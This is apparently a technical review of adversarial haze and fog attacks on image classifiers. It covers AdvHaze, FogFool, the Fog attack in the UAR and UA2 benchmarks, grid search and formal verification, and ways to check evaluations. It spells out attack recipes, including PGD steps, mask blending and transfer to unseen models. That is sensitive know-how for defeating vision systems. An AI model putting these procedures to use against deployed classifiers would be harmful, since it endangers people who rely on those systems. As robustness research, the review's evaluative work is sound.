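| Classifier | ImageNet, one haze | ImageNet, per pixel | NIPS 2017, one haze | NIPS 2017, per pixel |
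|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 2.88% | 99.22% | 6.28% | 99.86% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.37% | 99.48% | 11.84% | 99.57% |
| Inception-V3 | 8.15% | 96.40% | 15.26% | 99.43% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.07% | 99.95% | 17.40% | 99.86% |

These are success rates, which the authors define as the number of misclassified images divided by the total. The total probably leaves out images that the classifier gets wrong in clear air. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), a study of rotated and shifted photographs, a standard ResNet-50 mislabels 24% of clean ImageNet images, and it's hard to see how a haze attack could bring that down to 5%.

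The two versions use the same depth map, starting haze, step size and number of steps. As far as the paper shows, they differ only in whether the haze can vary across the image. The global attack starts with a full layer of haze (A = 0.9, β = 0.1) and adjusts it for ten steps, but at least 90% of the ImageNet images keep their correct labels. When the haze can vary, the attack succeeds on nearly all of them. It would be badly misleading to say that haze fools classifiers 99% of the time, because haze as such does little damage here.

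An attacker who controls only one or two numbers is not always weak. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, report that random changes of up to 40% in overall brightness, a single number, cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%. The global haze attack fails partly because it is restricted to mild haze. A much larger β would presumably fool every classifier by hiding everything in the image.

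Gao and colleagues did not test random patchy haze with the same smoothing and range as their inhomogeneous attack, so it is unclear how much of the 99% comes from the search and how much from the patchiness itself. The search probably accounts for most of it, since randomly placed patches would not be aimed at the classifier's weak spots, but the experiment would have been easy to run.

The authors measured image quality with NIQE, an automatic score that doesn't compare a picture to the original. Lower is better. The global haze scored about 5.0 on ImageNet and 5.2 on the NIPS images, and the per-pixel haze scored about 5.7 and 5.8. The noise baselines varied widely. On ImageNet, one large noise step scored between 16 and 35, depending on the target, and ten small steps with momentum scored between 7 and 10. But ten small steps without momentum scored between 4.8 and 5.3, better than the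 per-pixel haze, at almost the same success rate as the haze.

NIQE is a poor measure of how natural the haze looks, and Gao and colleagues admit that it doesn't reflect quality perfectly. One of their noise baselines scored about 5.0 despite blotches that anyone can see. They argue that the haze looks natural by showing a few example images, where it does avoid the strange textures of the noise attacks. They don't report testing whether people can still recognize the objects.

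### What the smoothing filter decides

The smoothing filter distinguishes the inhomogeneous attack from an ordinary pixel attack in grey, and the filter's width determines how much the two differ. Gao and colleagues don't report the width.

If the raw map contains stripes that repeat every L pixels, a Gaussian filter with standard deviation σ multiplies their strength by exp(−2π²σ²/L²). The table gives the fraction of stripe strength that remains and roughly how many independent values each smoothed map holds for a 224 × 224 picture, calculated as the number of pixels divided by 4πσ².

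| Filter width σ | Stripes every 4 pixels | Every 16 pixels | Every 64 pixels | Independent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 29% | 93% | 99.5% | 4,000 |
| 3 pixels | 0% | 50% | 96% | 440 |
| 10 pixels | 0% | 0% | 62% | 40 |

The raw β map can vary by 0.1 in either direction. For the dark pixel at depth 5, where the slope for β is 2.12, a shift of 0.1 would change the brightness by about 0.21. A filter one pixel wide keeps 29% of a pattern of stripes four pixels apart, leaving a brightness change of about 0.06, which is more than the 0.039 allowed for the noise attacks. An attack with this filter could therefore hide a full-strength noise attack in its haze, but only in shades of grey.

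A filter width of 3 pixels removes the fine stripes, but blobs 16 pixels apart still change the pixel by about 0.1, giving a blotchy haze that could perhaps pass for drifting mist. At a width of 10, the attacker can place about 40 patches of β and 40 of A. A 99% success rate at that width would be much more worrying than the same rate at a width of 1. A useful replication would plot success against σ, from no filter to the global attack, which is the limit of a very wide filter.

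The smoothness of the fog also depends on where the filter is applied. In AdvHaze, the filter is part of the renderer. The attacker tunes a raw map, which the renderer smooths once. The gradients pass back through the same filter, so each raw value is updated using a weighted average of the gradients around it. Zhuang and colleagues, in their attack on aerial photographs, instead smooth the fog mask itself after every update, so earlier changes are filtered more times than later ones. Ten passes of a Gaussian filter have the same effect as one pass of a filter 3.2 times as wide. The same nominal width therefore gives much smoother fog in their scheme, except for grain added in the last few steps. The repeated filtering also gradually blurs the initial Perlin pattern.

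In both schemes, the filter doesn't blur the original photograph. AdvHaze doesn't smooth the depth map either, so object edges stay crisp in the haze.

### When the depth is wrong

Sharp edges in the haze are correct only if the depth map puts them in the right place. Suppose a dark signpost at depth 5 stands in front of a hill at depth 20, and the estimated outline of the post is shifted a few pixels sideways. The pixels along one side of the post then receive the hill's haze. Their brightness is 0.81 instead of about 0.48, which gives the post a bright rim that real haze would not produce. On the other side, a strip of the hill receives too little haze and looks too dark. The classifier may react to these rims, in which case the attack's success would be partly due to errors in the depth network.

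Depth errors also change how much haze the attacker can add, because transmission depends only on the product β·d. If the depth network puts an object at 20 when it is actually at 5, the attacker can add four times as much haze as the limits on β were meant to allow, and the dark pixel can reach 0.99 instead of 0.71. An underestimate makes the attacker weaker. The limit on β therefore reliably limits the haze only if the depth map is accurate, which usually can't be checked for a photograph from the internet.

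Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, give the most direct evidence on how much such errors matter. They use the same scattering formula to add haze to test photographs, without optimizing it, and they also rely on MiDaS for ImageNet. To check whether estimated depth is good enough, they generated 1,280 corrupted images from Replica, a dataset with true depths, for three kinds of corruption, once with true depth and once with estimated depth. A network's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.79.

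This is reassuring for a benchmark, which averages over many images, but less so for an attack. A correlation of 0.79 leaves over a third of the variation unexplained, and the network in the test predicted values for each pixel rather than classifying objects. Unlike random haze, optimized haze might also tend to gather where the depth map is wrong, because PGD adjusts the haze to increase the loss, and a misplaced edge in the depth map could make that easier.

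The method also makes a smaller physical error. The exponential formula holds for a uniform medium, as Ancuti and colleagues note. When haze varies from place to place, the β of a pixel can only be an average along the line of sight. The attack's β map reasonably describes this average at any one pixel, but nothing in the method makes the averages consistent with each other or with any real cloud of droplets in the scene. This hardly matters for a single photograph, but in a video the haze would have to stay consistent as the camera moves.

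### Checking every haze when there are only one or two numbers

The global attack has only two parameters, so optimizing it does not have to rely on gradients. This is a large advantage, though the attack may look weak.

Gradient search may well be unreliable here. Engstrom and colleagues attacked classifiers with rotations and shifts, which have three parameters: an angle and two distances. A gradient search of 200 steps reduced the accuracy of a standard ImageNet classifier from 76% to 63%. Trying ten random settings and keeping the worst reduced it to 48%, and trying all 775 settings on a grid reduced it to 31%. Their plots of the loss showed many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. This rarely happens with pixel attacks, and they suspect it is such an obstacle for rotations and shifts because there are so few parameters.

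Global haze could have the same problem. Gao and colleagues' attack tests about ten combinations of A and β, all along one path. A grid over the same range in steps of 0.01 has 21 × 21 = 441 combinations, so 441 passes through the network per image would almost completely settle whether any haze in that range fools it. A finer grid would probably add little. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compares a 775-point grid for rotations and shifts with one of 7,500 points, and the finer grid lowered accuracy only slightly further.

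For rotations on ImageNet, grid search lowered the classifier's accuracy by about three and a half times as many points as gradient search did. If the same factor applied to haze, the global attack would succeed on 10% to 31% of ImageNet images instead of 3% to 9%. There is no particular reason to expect this, since haze is a much gentler change than a 30° rotation. But even then the per-pixel attack would succeed far more often, and the conclusion about spatial freedom would still hold.

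Even a fine grid leaves gaps. Li and colleagues make this point about image transformations in general, since a continuous range has infinitely many settings. With a single parameter, however, a program can sometimes check the entire range and prove that no setting fools the classifier. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, do this for uniform haze. Their formula is

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C

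where C is a fixed haze colour and ε runs from 0 (clear air) to 1 (a solid block of colour). This is the scattering formula with t = 1 − ε at every pixel, and depth plays no part.

As ε grows, the image moves along a straight line from the photograph to the haze colour. Many neural networks consist only of weighted sums and switches that pass positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Along a straight line, each output of such a network is made up of finitely many straight segments joined at corners. Paterson and colleagues use Marabou, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution. The constraints describe the network, the haze formula, a limit 0 ≤ ε ≤ p, and the requirement that some wrong label score at least as high as the right one. If Marabou proves that no solution exists, the classifier withstands every haze up to p. If a solution exists, Marabou returns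 an ε that fools the classifier.

They also ran a quick test, a binary search that tries ε = 0.5, then 0.25 if the classifier failed or 0.75 if it didn't, and keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002. On small networks that classify German speed-limit signs, the quick test and the proof gave the same threshold for all 30 images.

For one truck image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, the binary search and the proof gave different results. The network labelled the image correctly in very thin haze, but the label changed to "automobile" at ε = 0.0723, was "truck" again at 0.18, and became "bird" at 0.365. The binary search reported 0.365 as the point of failure. It must have found the label correct at 0.25 and then tested only thicker haze, so it missed the failure at 0.0723, which the proof found. An engineer relying on the binary search would have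 overestimated the haze the classifier could handle by a factor of five.

This is also the clearest evidence that more haze is not always worse for a classifier. An attack that tries only the strongest allowed haze can miss errors at weaker settings, and a gradient search that starts mid-range can move away from them.

The thresholds also show that the usual pixel test is a poor predictor of robustness to haze. For one speed-sign image, two networks had the same proven threshold against small pixel changes, 0.002, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another image, the network with the lower pixel threshold (0.002 versus 0.006) withstood more haze (0.623 versus 0.525).

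Such thresholds can be misleading. At ε = 1 every picture is the same block of colour, and the two most accurate speed-sign networks assigned that block to one particular class. Signs of that class were therefore still classified correctly when haze hid them completely. For these signs, a proof of robustness up to ε = 1 would be valid but worthless as evidence that the network can recognise them through haze.

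Proofs of this kind are far from covering AdvHaze. Paterson and colleagues applied Marabou only to their simplest networks, with images of 32 × 32 pixels and clean accuracies between 47% and 85%. Depth also makes the proof harder, because pixels at different depths lose transmission at different rates as β rises, so the picture moves along a curve. A tool that handles only straight pieces would have to enclose the curve in small boxes and check each one. When β is fixed, the hazy picture still changes linearly with A, so a program could prove robustness for every airlight between 0.8 and 1.0, one value of β at a time.

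Adding haze with coefficient β₁ and then more with β₂, using the same airlight and depths, multiplies the two transmissions. Since exp(−β₁·d)·exp(−β₂·d) = exp(−(β₁ + β₂)·d), the result is the same as one layer of haze with coefficient β₁ + β₂. Li and colleagues require this property for one of their certificates, where applying a transformation twice must equal applying it once with another parameter. They classify many randomly transformed copies of a picture, return the most likely label, and calculate how far the parameter can move before that label could change. The certificate covers this voting classifier, not the original network. It would suit uniform haze well, but haze that varies with depth is harder to certify because the defender has only the hazy picture and would have to estimate from it the same depth map that the attacker estimated from the clear one.

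Neither a grid search nor a proof is practical against the per-pixel attack, which has 100,000 raw numbers. Even with only two values for each number, the grid would have 2^100,000 points, and a proof would have to cover a region with as many dimensions as the smoothed maps have independent values. When haze varies across the picture, gradient search is the only practical way to look for the worst case.

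## Searching for the worst fog and scoring a classifier against it

An attacker with tens of thousands of noise coefficients can't try every fog, so the published noise-field attacks search with projected gradient descent. For one photograph, the search goes like this:

1. Draw a random starting value for every coefficient, inside the allowed range.
2. Build the fog map from the coefficients and blend it into the photograph.
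3. Run the classifier on the foggy picture and compute the loss.
4. Compute the slope of the loss for every coefficient, and move each coefficient by a fixed step in the direction that helps the attacker.
5. If a coefficient has left the allowed range, return it to the nearest end.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The first image in this loop contains ordinary random fog, so the classifier's accuracy at that point can serve as a baseline without a separate test. An evaluator who records it can later tell how many of the errors came from the search.

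A step can overshoot, so the last picture isn't always the worst one. The classifier may mislabel the photograph in round 60 and get it right again in round 80. The evaluator should therefore keep the fog with the highest loss so far, or stop as soon as the label is wrong.

Under an L∞ limit, which caps each coefficient separately, PGD normally uses only the sign of each slope in step 4, as AdvHaze does. The attacker can move weak coefficients as far as strong ones because moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

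Kang and colleagues pick a random target class for each picture, while Kaufmann and colleagues accept any wrong label. The formula Kaufmann and colleagues give for this search minimizes the loss for the true label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, that would make the classifier more accurate, so anyone rebuilding the attack from the formula has to flip the sign.

### Settings in the two published fog attacks

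| | Kang and colleagues, training | Kang and colleagues, testing | Kaufmann and colleagues, ImageNet | Kaufmann and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | One random wrong class | One random wrong class | Any wrong class | Any wrong class |
| Steps | 10 | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Step size | 0.01 | 0.0022 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Farthest a coefficient can travel | 0.1 | 0.45 | 4 | 2 |
| What ε limits | Amount of fog | Amount of fog | Coefficients | Coefficients |
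| Values of ε | 128 to 8,192 | 128 to 8,192 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |

The fourth row is the number of steps times the step size, assuming that each step moves a coefficient by the full step size.

Kang and colleagues set their step size to √(0.001/N), where N is the number of steps. The formula doesn't include ε because ε doesn't affect the range of their coefficients. As N grows, each step gets smaller but the total distance, √(0.001·N), increases. It is 0.1 for 10 steps, 0.45 for 200 and 1 for 1,000.

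If the coefficients can vary over a range one unit wide, the 10-step attack that makes the training fog can move each one by at most a tenth of that range, so the training fog stays close to the random fog it started from. The 200-step test attack can't move a coefficient even half the range, and it would take 1,000 steps for every coefficient to be able to get from one end to the other. The classifier therefore trains on much milder fog patterns than it is tested on, even when the amount of fog is the same.

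The newer attack has the opposite problem. At ε = 0.5 the range is 1 unit wide, and a coefficient can cross it four times in 80 steps of 0.05. At ε = 0.3 each step covers a twelfth of the range, which is too coarse to settle on an exact peak. Kaufmann and colleagues tried many step sizes for each attack and kept the most effective, so 0.05 presumably did better than smaller sizes within 80 steps. Someone with more computing time could start at 0.05 and shrink the step size towards the end.

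### What a strength limit of 8,192 does to a picture

Brightness in an ordinary image file runs from 0 to 255, so a fog limit of 8,192 can't be the most a pixel may change. It does seem to be measured in the same brightness levels, since the limits Kang and colleagues list for their L∞ pixel attack run from 1 to 32 out of 255.

The authors describe Fog in words and give no blending formula. The most natural reading is the usual additive rule, x′ = (x + c·m)/(1 + c), with c = ε/255. Under that assumption, the six limits have these effects:

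| ε | Amount of fog, c | Share of the scene's light, t | Contrast left between black and white (255 in clear air) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 170 |
| 256 | 1 | 0.50 | 127 |
| 512 | 2 | 0.33 | 85 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.11 | 28 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 0.06 | 15 |
| 8,192 | 32 | 0.03 | 8 |

The program must rescale somehow, rather than just add ε·m to each pixel and cut off the result at 255. Without rescaling, at ε = 8,192, every pixel where the map exceeds about 0.03 would be pure white, and no classifier could recognize anything. But Kang and colleagues report that a classifier trained on this fog still labels 64.7% of test pictures correctly at that strength.

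Even under the additive rule, 64.7% is surprisingly high for a picture that keeps 3% of the scene's light. Two pixels that differ by 33 levels in the clear photograph differ by one level in this fog. Attack code usually passes unrounded numbers to the network, which can detect differences too small to survive in a saved image file. Saving and reloading the pictures may therefore lower a classifier's score in very thick fog, which is easy to test.

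The two meanings of ε also affect which fogs the attacker can use. In the newer attack, every fog allowed at ε = 0.3 is also allowed at 0.5, so the true worst-case accuracy can't rise as ε grows. In the older attack, ε sets the amount of fog, and the fogs available at 8,192 don't include those at 128, so accuracy could rise with ε even if the search works properly. An evaluator can cover the thinner fogs by counting a picture as correct only if the classifier gets it right at every strength up to the limit. This gives a lower accuracy than testing at the top strength alone, unless every picture that fails at a lower strength also fails at the top one.

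### Why random tries don't find the worst fog

The simplest alternative to PGD is to draw many random fogs and keep the worst. In the comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, this left the classifier with 74.1% accuracy after 1,000 tries, compared with 7.2% after gradient search.

They don't name the classifier. It was almost certainly not a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, because a single random draw of the same attacks already reduces that network's accuracy to 55.2%, and accuracy on the worst of 1,000 draws can't be higher than on one draw. The 7.2% figure is close to the 7.4% they report for a standard network on CIFAR-10, so they may have used that dataset for the comparison. The gap is too large for this to change the conclusion, but the numbers can't be assumed to apply to ImageNet.

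A simple calculation shows why random search does so badly. Suppose that the fog has n coefficients between −ε and ε, and that the loss changes in proportion to each of them with a slope of size g, upwards for some and downwards for others. Gradient search moves every coefficient to the end that raises the loss, for a total rise of n·g·ε. In a random fog, about half the coefficients push the wrong way. The rise scatters around zero, with a standard deviation of g·ε·√(n/3). The best of 1,000 random fogs typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so it achieves this share of the possible rise:

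3.2 / √(3n)

With the 65,535 coefficients of a 256 × 256 map, 1,000 random tries get 0.7% of the possible rise, and a million would get only 1.1%. With the 15 coefficients of the two coarsest levels, 1,000 tries get almost half of the possible rise, and with two or three parameters they get close to all of it.

Real slopes differ in size, and if a few coarse coefficients matter much more than the rest, random search does better than 0.7%. The loss also isn't linear. Still, the formula explains why trying many settings worked well for rotations and shifts but works poorly here.

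### Adversarial training accuracy and UAR

Measuring accuracy at only one attack strength can be misleading. Kang and colleagues tested a classifier trained on L2 pixel attacks against Elastic, an attack that warps the picture. The classifier seemed robust at small strengths but failed at larger ones, so they test each attack at six strengths. The sixth strength of one attack may be much harder than the sixth of another, so they also need a measure of how hard each attack is at each strength.

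They use the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), which is the best accuracy against attack A at strength ε that they could reach by training a classifier against A. Training at a strength higher than ε usually works best, because their training program draws a random strength below the chosen maximum for each picture, so most training pictures are milder than that maximum. All the ATA values for ImageNet come from one architecture, ResNet-50, and from ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class.

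UAR, short for Unforeseen Attack Robustness, divides the accuracies of the classifier M by these reference values:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Here Acc(A, ε, M) is the percentage of test pictures that M labels correctly after attack A at strength ε.

Suppose a classifier scores 80%, 70%, 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% at the six fog strengths. These accuracies add up to 250, and the six ATA values for Fog add up to 449.6, so the classifier's UAR is 100 × 250/449.6 = 55.6. The same accuracies against the L∞ pixel attack, whose ATA values add up to 362.8, would give a UAR of 68.9. The fog score is lower because training works better against fog than against L∞ attacks, which makes the reference accuracies higher.

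A second classifier with accuracies of 50%, 48%, 45%, 40%, 35% and 32% also totals 250 and has a UAR of 55.6. It is 30 points worse than the first in the thinnest fog and 22 points better in the thickest. The first is the better choice for a camera used mostly in light mist. UAR doesn't show that difference, so a report on fog should print the six accuracies next to it.

UAR can exceed 100 and isn't a percentage. A network larger than ResNet-50 that kept 86% accuracy at every strength would have a UAR of 115. Kang and colleagues still recommend dividing by the ResNet-50 values for every architecture, so that all networks are scored on the same scale.

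Small differences in UAR mean little because ImageNet-100 has only 5,000 validation images, and an accuracy near 50% measured on that many is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way. If the same images tend to fail at all six strengths, nearly all of that uncertainty carries over to the sum, and a fog UAR of 55.6 could as easily be 54 or 57.

Kang, Sun and colleagues supply the ATA values in *advex-uar*, their public code for the attacks, so anyone can compute a UAR from six test runs without training anything. Each fog run takes 200 steps on 5,000 pictures, so the six runs for one classifier need 6 million forward and backward passes. OpenAI promoted the measure and urged researchers to test their defences against Elastic, Fog, Gabor and Snow as well as the usual pixel attacks. The 2020 version of the benchmark also averages the UARs for six attacks, including Fog, into one number, mUAR.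 Fog counts for only a sixth of mUAR, so a classifier can score well on it and still do badly in fog.

### How the six fog strengths came about

Kang and colleagues choose the strengths from a list of candidates. The weakest is the largest ε at which a classifier trained against the attack still does about as well as on clean pictures, which on ImageNet-100 means within 3 points of 87%. The strongest is the smallest ε that either brings the trained classifier's accuracy below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people. They fill in the list by repeatedly doubling ε between these two, then pick the six strengths whose ATA values are closest to those of the L∞ pixel attack, measured by the sum of the six differences.

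For fog, doubling from 128 to 8,192 gives seven candidate values, of which 1,024 was dropped. The lowest value follows the rule exactly, since the ATA is 85.8% at 128, within 3 points of 87%, and 83.8% at 256, just outside that range.

The top end is more of a concern. The ATA at 8,192 is still 64.7%, far above 25%. A thicker fog would presumably have had a lower ATA, closer to the L∞ attack's 12.9% at its sixth strength. So 8,192 was probably the thickest fog on the list, and the authors probably stopped there because the pictures had begun to confuse people. One sixth of the fog UAR would then come from pictures in which a person may not be able to name the object, and a classifier that fails on them hasn't necessarily made a mistake that a person would avoid.

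It also means that the matching failed for the strongest fogs. At strength 6, ATA is 64.7% for fog and 12.9% for the pixel attack, and at strength 5 the values are 67.9% and 40.1%. Dividing by ATA corrects for this in the total, but fog and a pixel attack at strength 6 are not equally hard.

### UA2 leaves fog out

In the 2023 rewrite, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced UAR with a simpler score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2. It is the plain average of a classifier's accuracy under eight core attacks, each at one fixed strength:

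UA2 = (1/8) × [Acc(A₁, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A₈, ε₈, M)]

UA2 is not divided by a reference value, so a score of 20 means the classifier labels 20% of attacked pictures correctly on average. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high strength, which give three versions of the score. The paper normally reports the medium-strength score.

The eight core attacks are JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow and Gabor. Fog is one of eleven further attacks they offer for tuning defences and fuller tests. They chose the core set for its diversity and its effectiveness against models of different sizes, and give no separate reason for leaving Fog out.

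A high UA2 is weak evidence of robustness to fog. The best classifier in the main comparison was DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, with a UA2 of 27.7%. Its accuracy under the individual attacks ranged from 14.2% for Snow, the only weather among the eight, to 46.2% for Kaleidoscope, which lays coloured polygons over the picture. Because accuracy varies so much between these attacks, their average is a poor guide to accuracy under a ninth. To measure robustness to fog, it's better to run the Fog attack and report accuracy at ε = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 separately. Those figures aren't comparable with a fog UAR, which defines ε differently, uses an attack with a different aim and divides by ATA.

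### When a high score only means that the search failed

High accuracy under attack needs more checking than low accuracy, because the search may have missed a fog that fools the classifier. When an attack succeeds, the foggy images are proof that anyone can inspect.

Kaufmann and colleagues give a good example, though with pixel attacks instead of fog. Under ordinary PGD, two sizes of DINOv2 kept between 11% and 17% accuracy on ImageNet, which is impressive for networks without adversarial training. The researchers then ran AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks that adjust their own step sizes. The first, a version of PGD, cut accuracy to 1% or less. Adding a second version, which targets particular wrong classes, cut it to 0.0% at every attack strength.

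On a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks, the same test lowered accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%, at a perturbation limit of 4/255. PGD had overestimated the robustness of both networks, but none of DINOv2's accuracy under PGD held up in this test.

The PGD results had already suggested that the search might be failing on the larger DINOv2. When the limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255, that model's accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4%, while the trained ResNet-50's fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. If accuracy hardly responds to a higher limit, the search probably can't find a useful direction.

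Fog shows a similar plateau. When the older limit rises from 2,048 to 8,192, classifiers trained on fog lose only about four points. The plateau might be real, if these classifiers have learned to ignore smooth grey patterns of any strength, or it might appear only because the search stalls in thick fog. A stronger optimizer could show which explanation is right.

AutoAttack works on pixels, so it can't run on fog without changes. Adapting it to the newer attack isn't hard in principle, because the limit on the fog coefficients has the same form as an L∞ limit on pixels. A programmer can treat the fog renderer and the classifier as one network that takes the coefficients as input. The main change is to remove the part of AutoAttack that keeps its input between 0 and 1, as pixel values must be. Until someone does this, DINOv2's UA2 is also somewhat suspect, because it comes from the same basic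 PGD that overestimated the network's robustness to pixel changes.

The easiest way to check an attack's strength is to run it for more steps. Kang and colleagues reran their grid of attacks and trained classifiers with 50 steps instead of 200 and found only minor differences, but both numbers may be too small. They mention another group's classifier that seemed robust to L2 attacks until a test with a million steps showed that it was much weaker. Under Kang and colleagues' step rule, a fog coefficient can move 0.22 in 50 steps and 0.45 in 200, and neither is enough to cross a range of width 1. Running 1,000 or 5,000 steps on a few hundred pictures would be more informative than comparing 50 with 200.

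The random start also needs checking. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated their attacks with five random seeds, and the UA2 of a standard ResNet-50 varied with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. The average is therefore stable, but one start per picture may still not be enough to find the worst fog.

Suppose a classifier has about 10% accuracy on 50,000 pictures after each run of the search. If it classifies the same 5,000 pictures correctly every time, a second start changes nothing. If it classifies a different random tenth correctly each time, accuracy still varies by only about 0.13 points between runs, but combining two starts would leave 1% and combining three would leave 0.1%. A small standard deviation between runs therefore doesn't show whether more starts would lower accuracy. An evaluator has to record which pictures are classified correctly in each run and count only those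 that are correct in all of them.

In the newer fog attack, every fog allowed at ε = 0.3 is also allowed at 0.5, so the worst fog found at 0.3 is another useful starting point for the search at 0.5. Accuracy then can't rise with ε, as long as the evaluator keeps the worst fog from each run. If accuracy rises without this precaution, the search at the larger ε is clearly failing.

A tester should also check that gradients reach the fog. For example, a defence that makes the network's output jump in small steps gives PGD gradients of zero, so it looks robust when it isn't. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore require defenders to let the attacker compute gradients.

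Old code is another risk. *ddkang/advex-uar issues and pull requests*, Ecosyste.ms' index of reports about the public code for the 2019 attacks, lists a user complaint titled "Adversarial Robustness of trained models does not match results in the paper". It also lists a fix to the Gabor attack for newer versions of PyTorch, and one for pixel and JPEG attacks that returned invalid numbers when the gradient was zero. Anyone who uses the released classifiers should first measure their accuracy again. An error in the ATA values would multiply all fog UARs by the same factor, which would distort comparisons between fog and other attacks without changing how classifiers rank in fog.

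### Checking that people can still name the object

These checks matter little if the fog has hidden the object. Kaufmann and colleagues paid people to label attacked pictures and took the majority vote of four raters for each one. The raters chose from a list of labels or marked the picture as too corrupted. They labelled 95.4% of the clean pictures correctly and about 91% of the attacked ones. Their accuracy was 90.0% on Snow and lowest, at 80.2%, on Glitch, which shifts colours in horizontal bars. They marked 16% of the Glitch pictures as corrupted.

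The study covered the eight core attacks at medium strength, which don't include Fog. Its results don't apply to Fog, because fog removes contrast from the whole picture in a way that a Glitch or Wood pattern doesn't. Raters were also told that one of the listed labels was correct, which makes the task easier than naming an object without a list.

Raters in the study earned 5 cents per label. At that rate, a fog version with four labels for each of 500 pictures at three strengths would cost about $300 in pay. It should show people both the optimized fog and random fog with the same amount of haze. If people did equally well on both but the classifier did much worse on the optimized fog, the cause would be the fog's pattern rather than its thickness.

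People's answers could also be used to correct the classifier's score. If people can name the object in 70% of the foggy pictures and the classifier gets 20% right, all of them among those 70%, then its accuracy on the pictures people can recognize is 20/70, or 29%. This correction would probably be small at a fog limit of 0.3. At a limit of 8,192 in the older attack, where the picture may keep only 3% of the scene's light, pictures that people can't recognize could account for most of the classifier's errors.

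## Attacking without the target model's gradients

The gradient searches described so far need the target's weights. An attacker without them can optimize fog on a substitute model and use it against the target. This takes no queries but only works if the same fog also fools the target. The attacker can instead search by querying the target, but each candidate fog then requires a query, so the attacker has to describe the fog with few parameters.

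### AdvHaze on classifiers the attacker did not use

Gao and colleagues computed per-pixel haze on each of their four ImageNet classifiers and tested it on the other three. They did the same with MI-FGSM, a pixel attack that uses the same update rule and may change each pixel by up to 10/255. The table gives success rates on ImageNet in percent, with the haze first and MI-FGSM second.

| Computed on | Tried on DenseNet-161 | Tried on ResNet-50 | Tried on Inception-V3 | Tried on MobileNet-V2 |
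|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | – | 45.2 / 71.1 | 44.0 / 43.0 | 42.0 / 59.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.5 / 65.2 | – | 43.5 / 37.2 | 46.2 / 60.4 |
| Inception-V3 | 19.6 / 22.4 | 21.8 / 25.5 | – | 27.2 / 32.7 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 32.8 / 36.8 | 39.3 / 47.2 | 41.8 / 32.4 | – |

The haze beat the noise only when the target was Inception-V3. Over all twelve pairs it averaged 37%, against 44% for MI-FGSM. On the 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition, the haze did slightly better, averaging 51% against 49% and beating MI-FGSM on seven of the twelve pairs. The abstract's claim of better transferability than the baselines therefore holds for the small dataset but not the large one.

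The version of AdvHaze that uses a single A and β for the whole picture is a useful control. Its transfer rates on ImageNet ranged from 2% to 7% and depended almost entirely on the target model. Inception-V3, for example, mislabeled 5.9%, 6.4% and 6.7% of the pictures whose uniform haze was computed on the other three models. These seem to be errors that mild haze causes whichever model it was computed on. Per-pixel haze caused several times as many errors, so uniform haze of similar density can't explain its success. Random patches of haze might explain some of it, but Gao and colleagues didn't test them.

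They checked whether haze and noise attacks succeed on the same pictures. For each pair of attacks, they divided the number of pictures on which both succeeded by the number on which at least one did. The overlap between haze and the noise attacks was usually smaller than the overlap among the noise attacks, so an attacker with several tries could gain by using both haze and noise.

### FogFool

Zhuang and colleagues call their attack on aerial photographs FogFool, and they designed it with transfer in mind. It works like this:

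1. Add six octaves of Perlin noise, halving the amplitude and doubling the frequency each time, to get a fog mask C with values between 0 and 1.
2. Whiten the mask slightly and blend it into the photograph.
3. Compute the slope of the cross-entropy loss for every value in the mask.
4. Move every mask value by 1/255, using the same momentum rule as AdvHaze, and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Blur the mask with a Gaussian filter 0.7 pixels wide, and go back to step 2, for 20 rounds in all.

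With the default settings, the blending comes to

x′ = 0.4·x + 0.48·C + 0.12

The mask has as many colour channels as the photograph, so it contains about 150,000 values at 224 × 224 pixels. Unless the code uses the same values in every channel, the search can tint the fog slightly.

Zhuang and colleagues say that they impose no explicit limit on the perturbation, but their settings imply one. Twenty steps of 1/255 can change a mask value by at most 20/255, and the blending multiplies that by 0.48. Apart from the effect of blurring on the starting pattern, the search can therefore shift a pixel by at most 9.6/255 from its value under the initial random fog. The random fog itself can change a pixel much more. For example, it raises a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 under a mask value of 0.5 to 0.44, a change of 61/255.

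The fog reduces the contrast of everything on the ground to 40%. Relative to the scene, a shift of 9.6/255 is therefore as large as a shift of 24/255 in clear air, which is too large to count as a faint pixel attack.

The repeated blur decides which patterns can reach this size. Suppose that the search strengthens a striped pattern by the full step in each of the 20 rounds. The stripes end up with about this height in the finished picture, on the 0–255 scale:

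| Distance between stripes | Height of the pattern |
|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.6 |
| 8 pixels | 2.8 |
| 16 pixels | 6.6 |
| 64 pixels | 9.4 |

The fog that FogFool optimizes really is smooth, then, even with a filter as narrow as 0.7 pixels.

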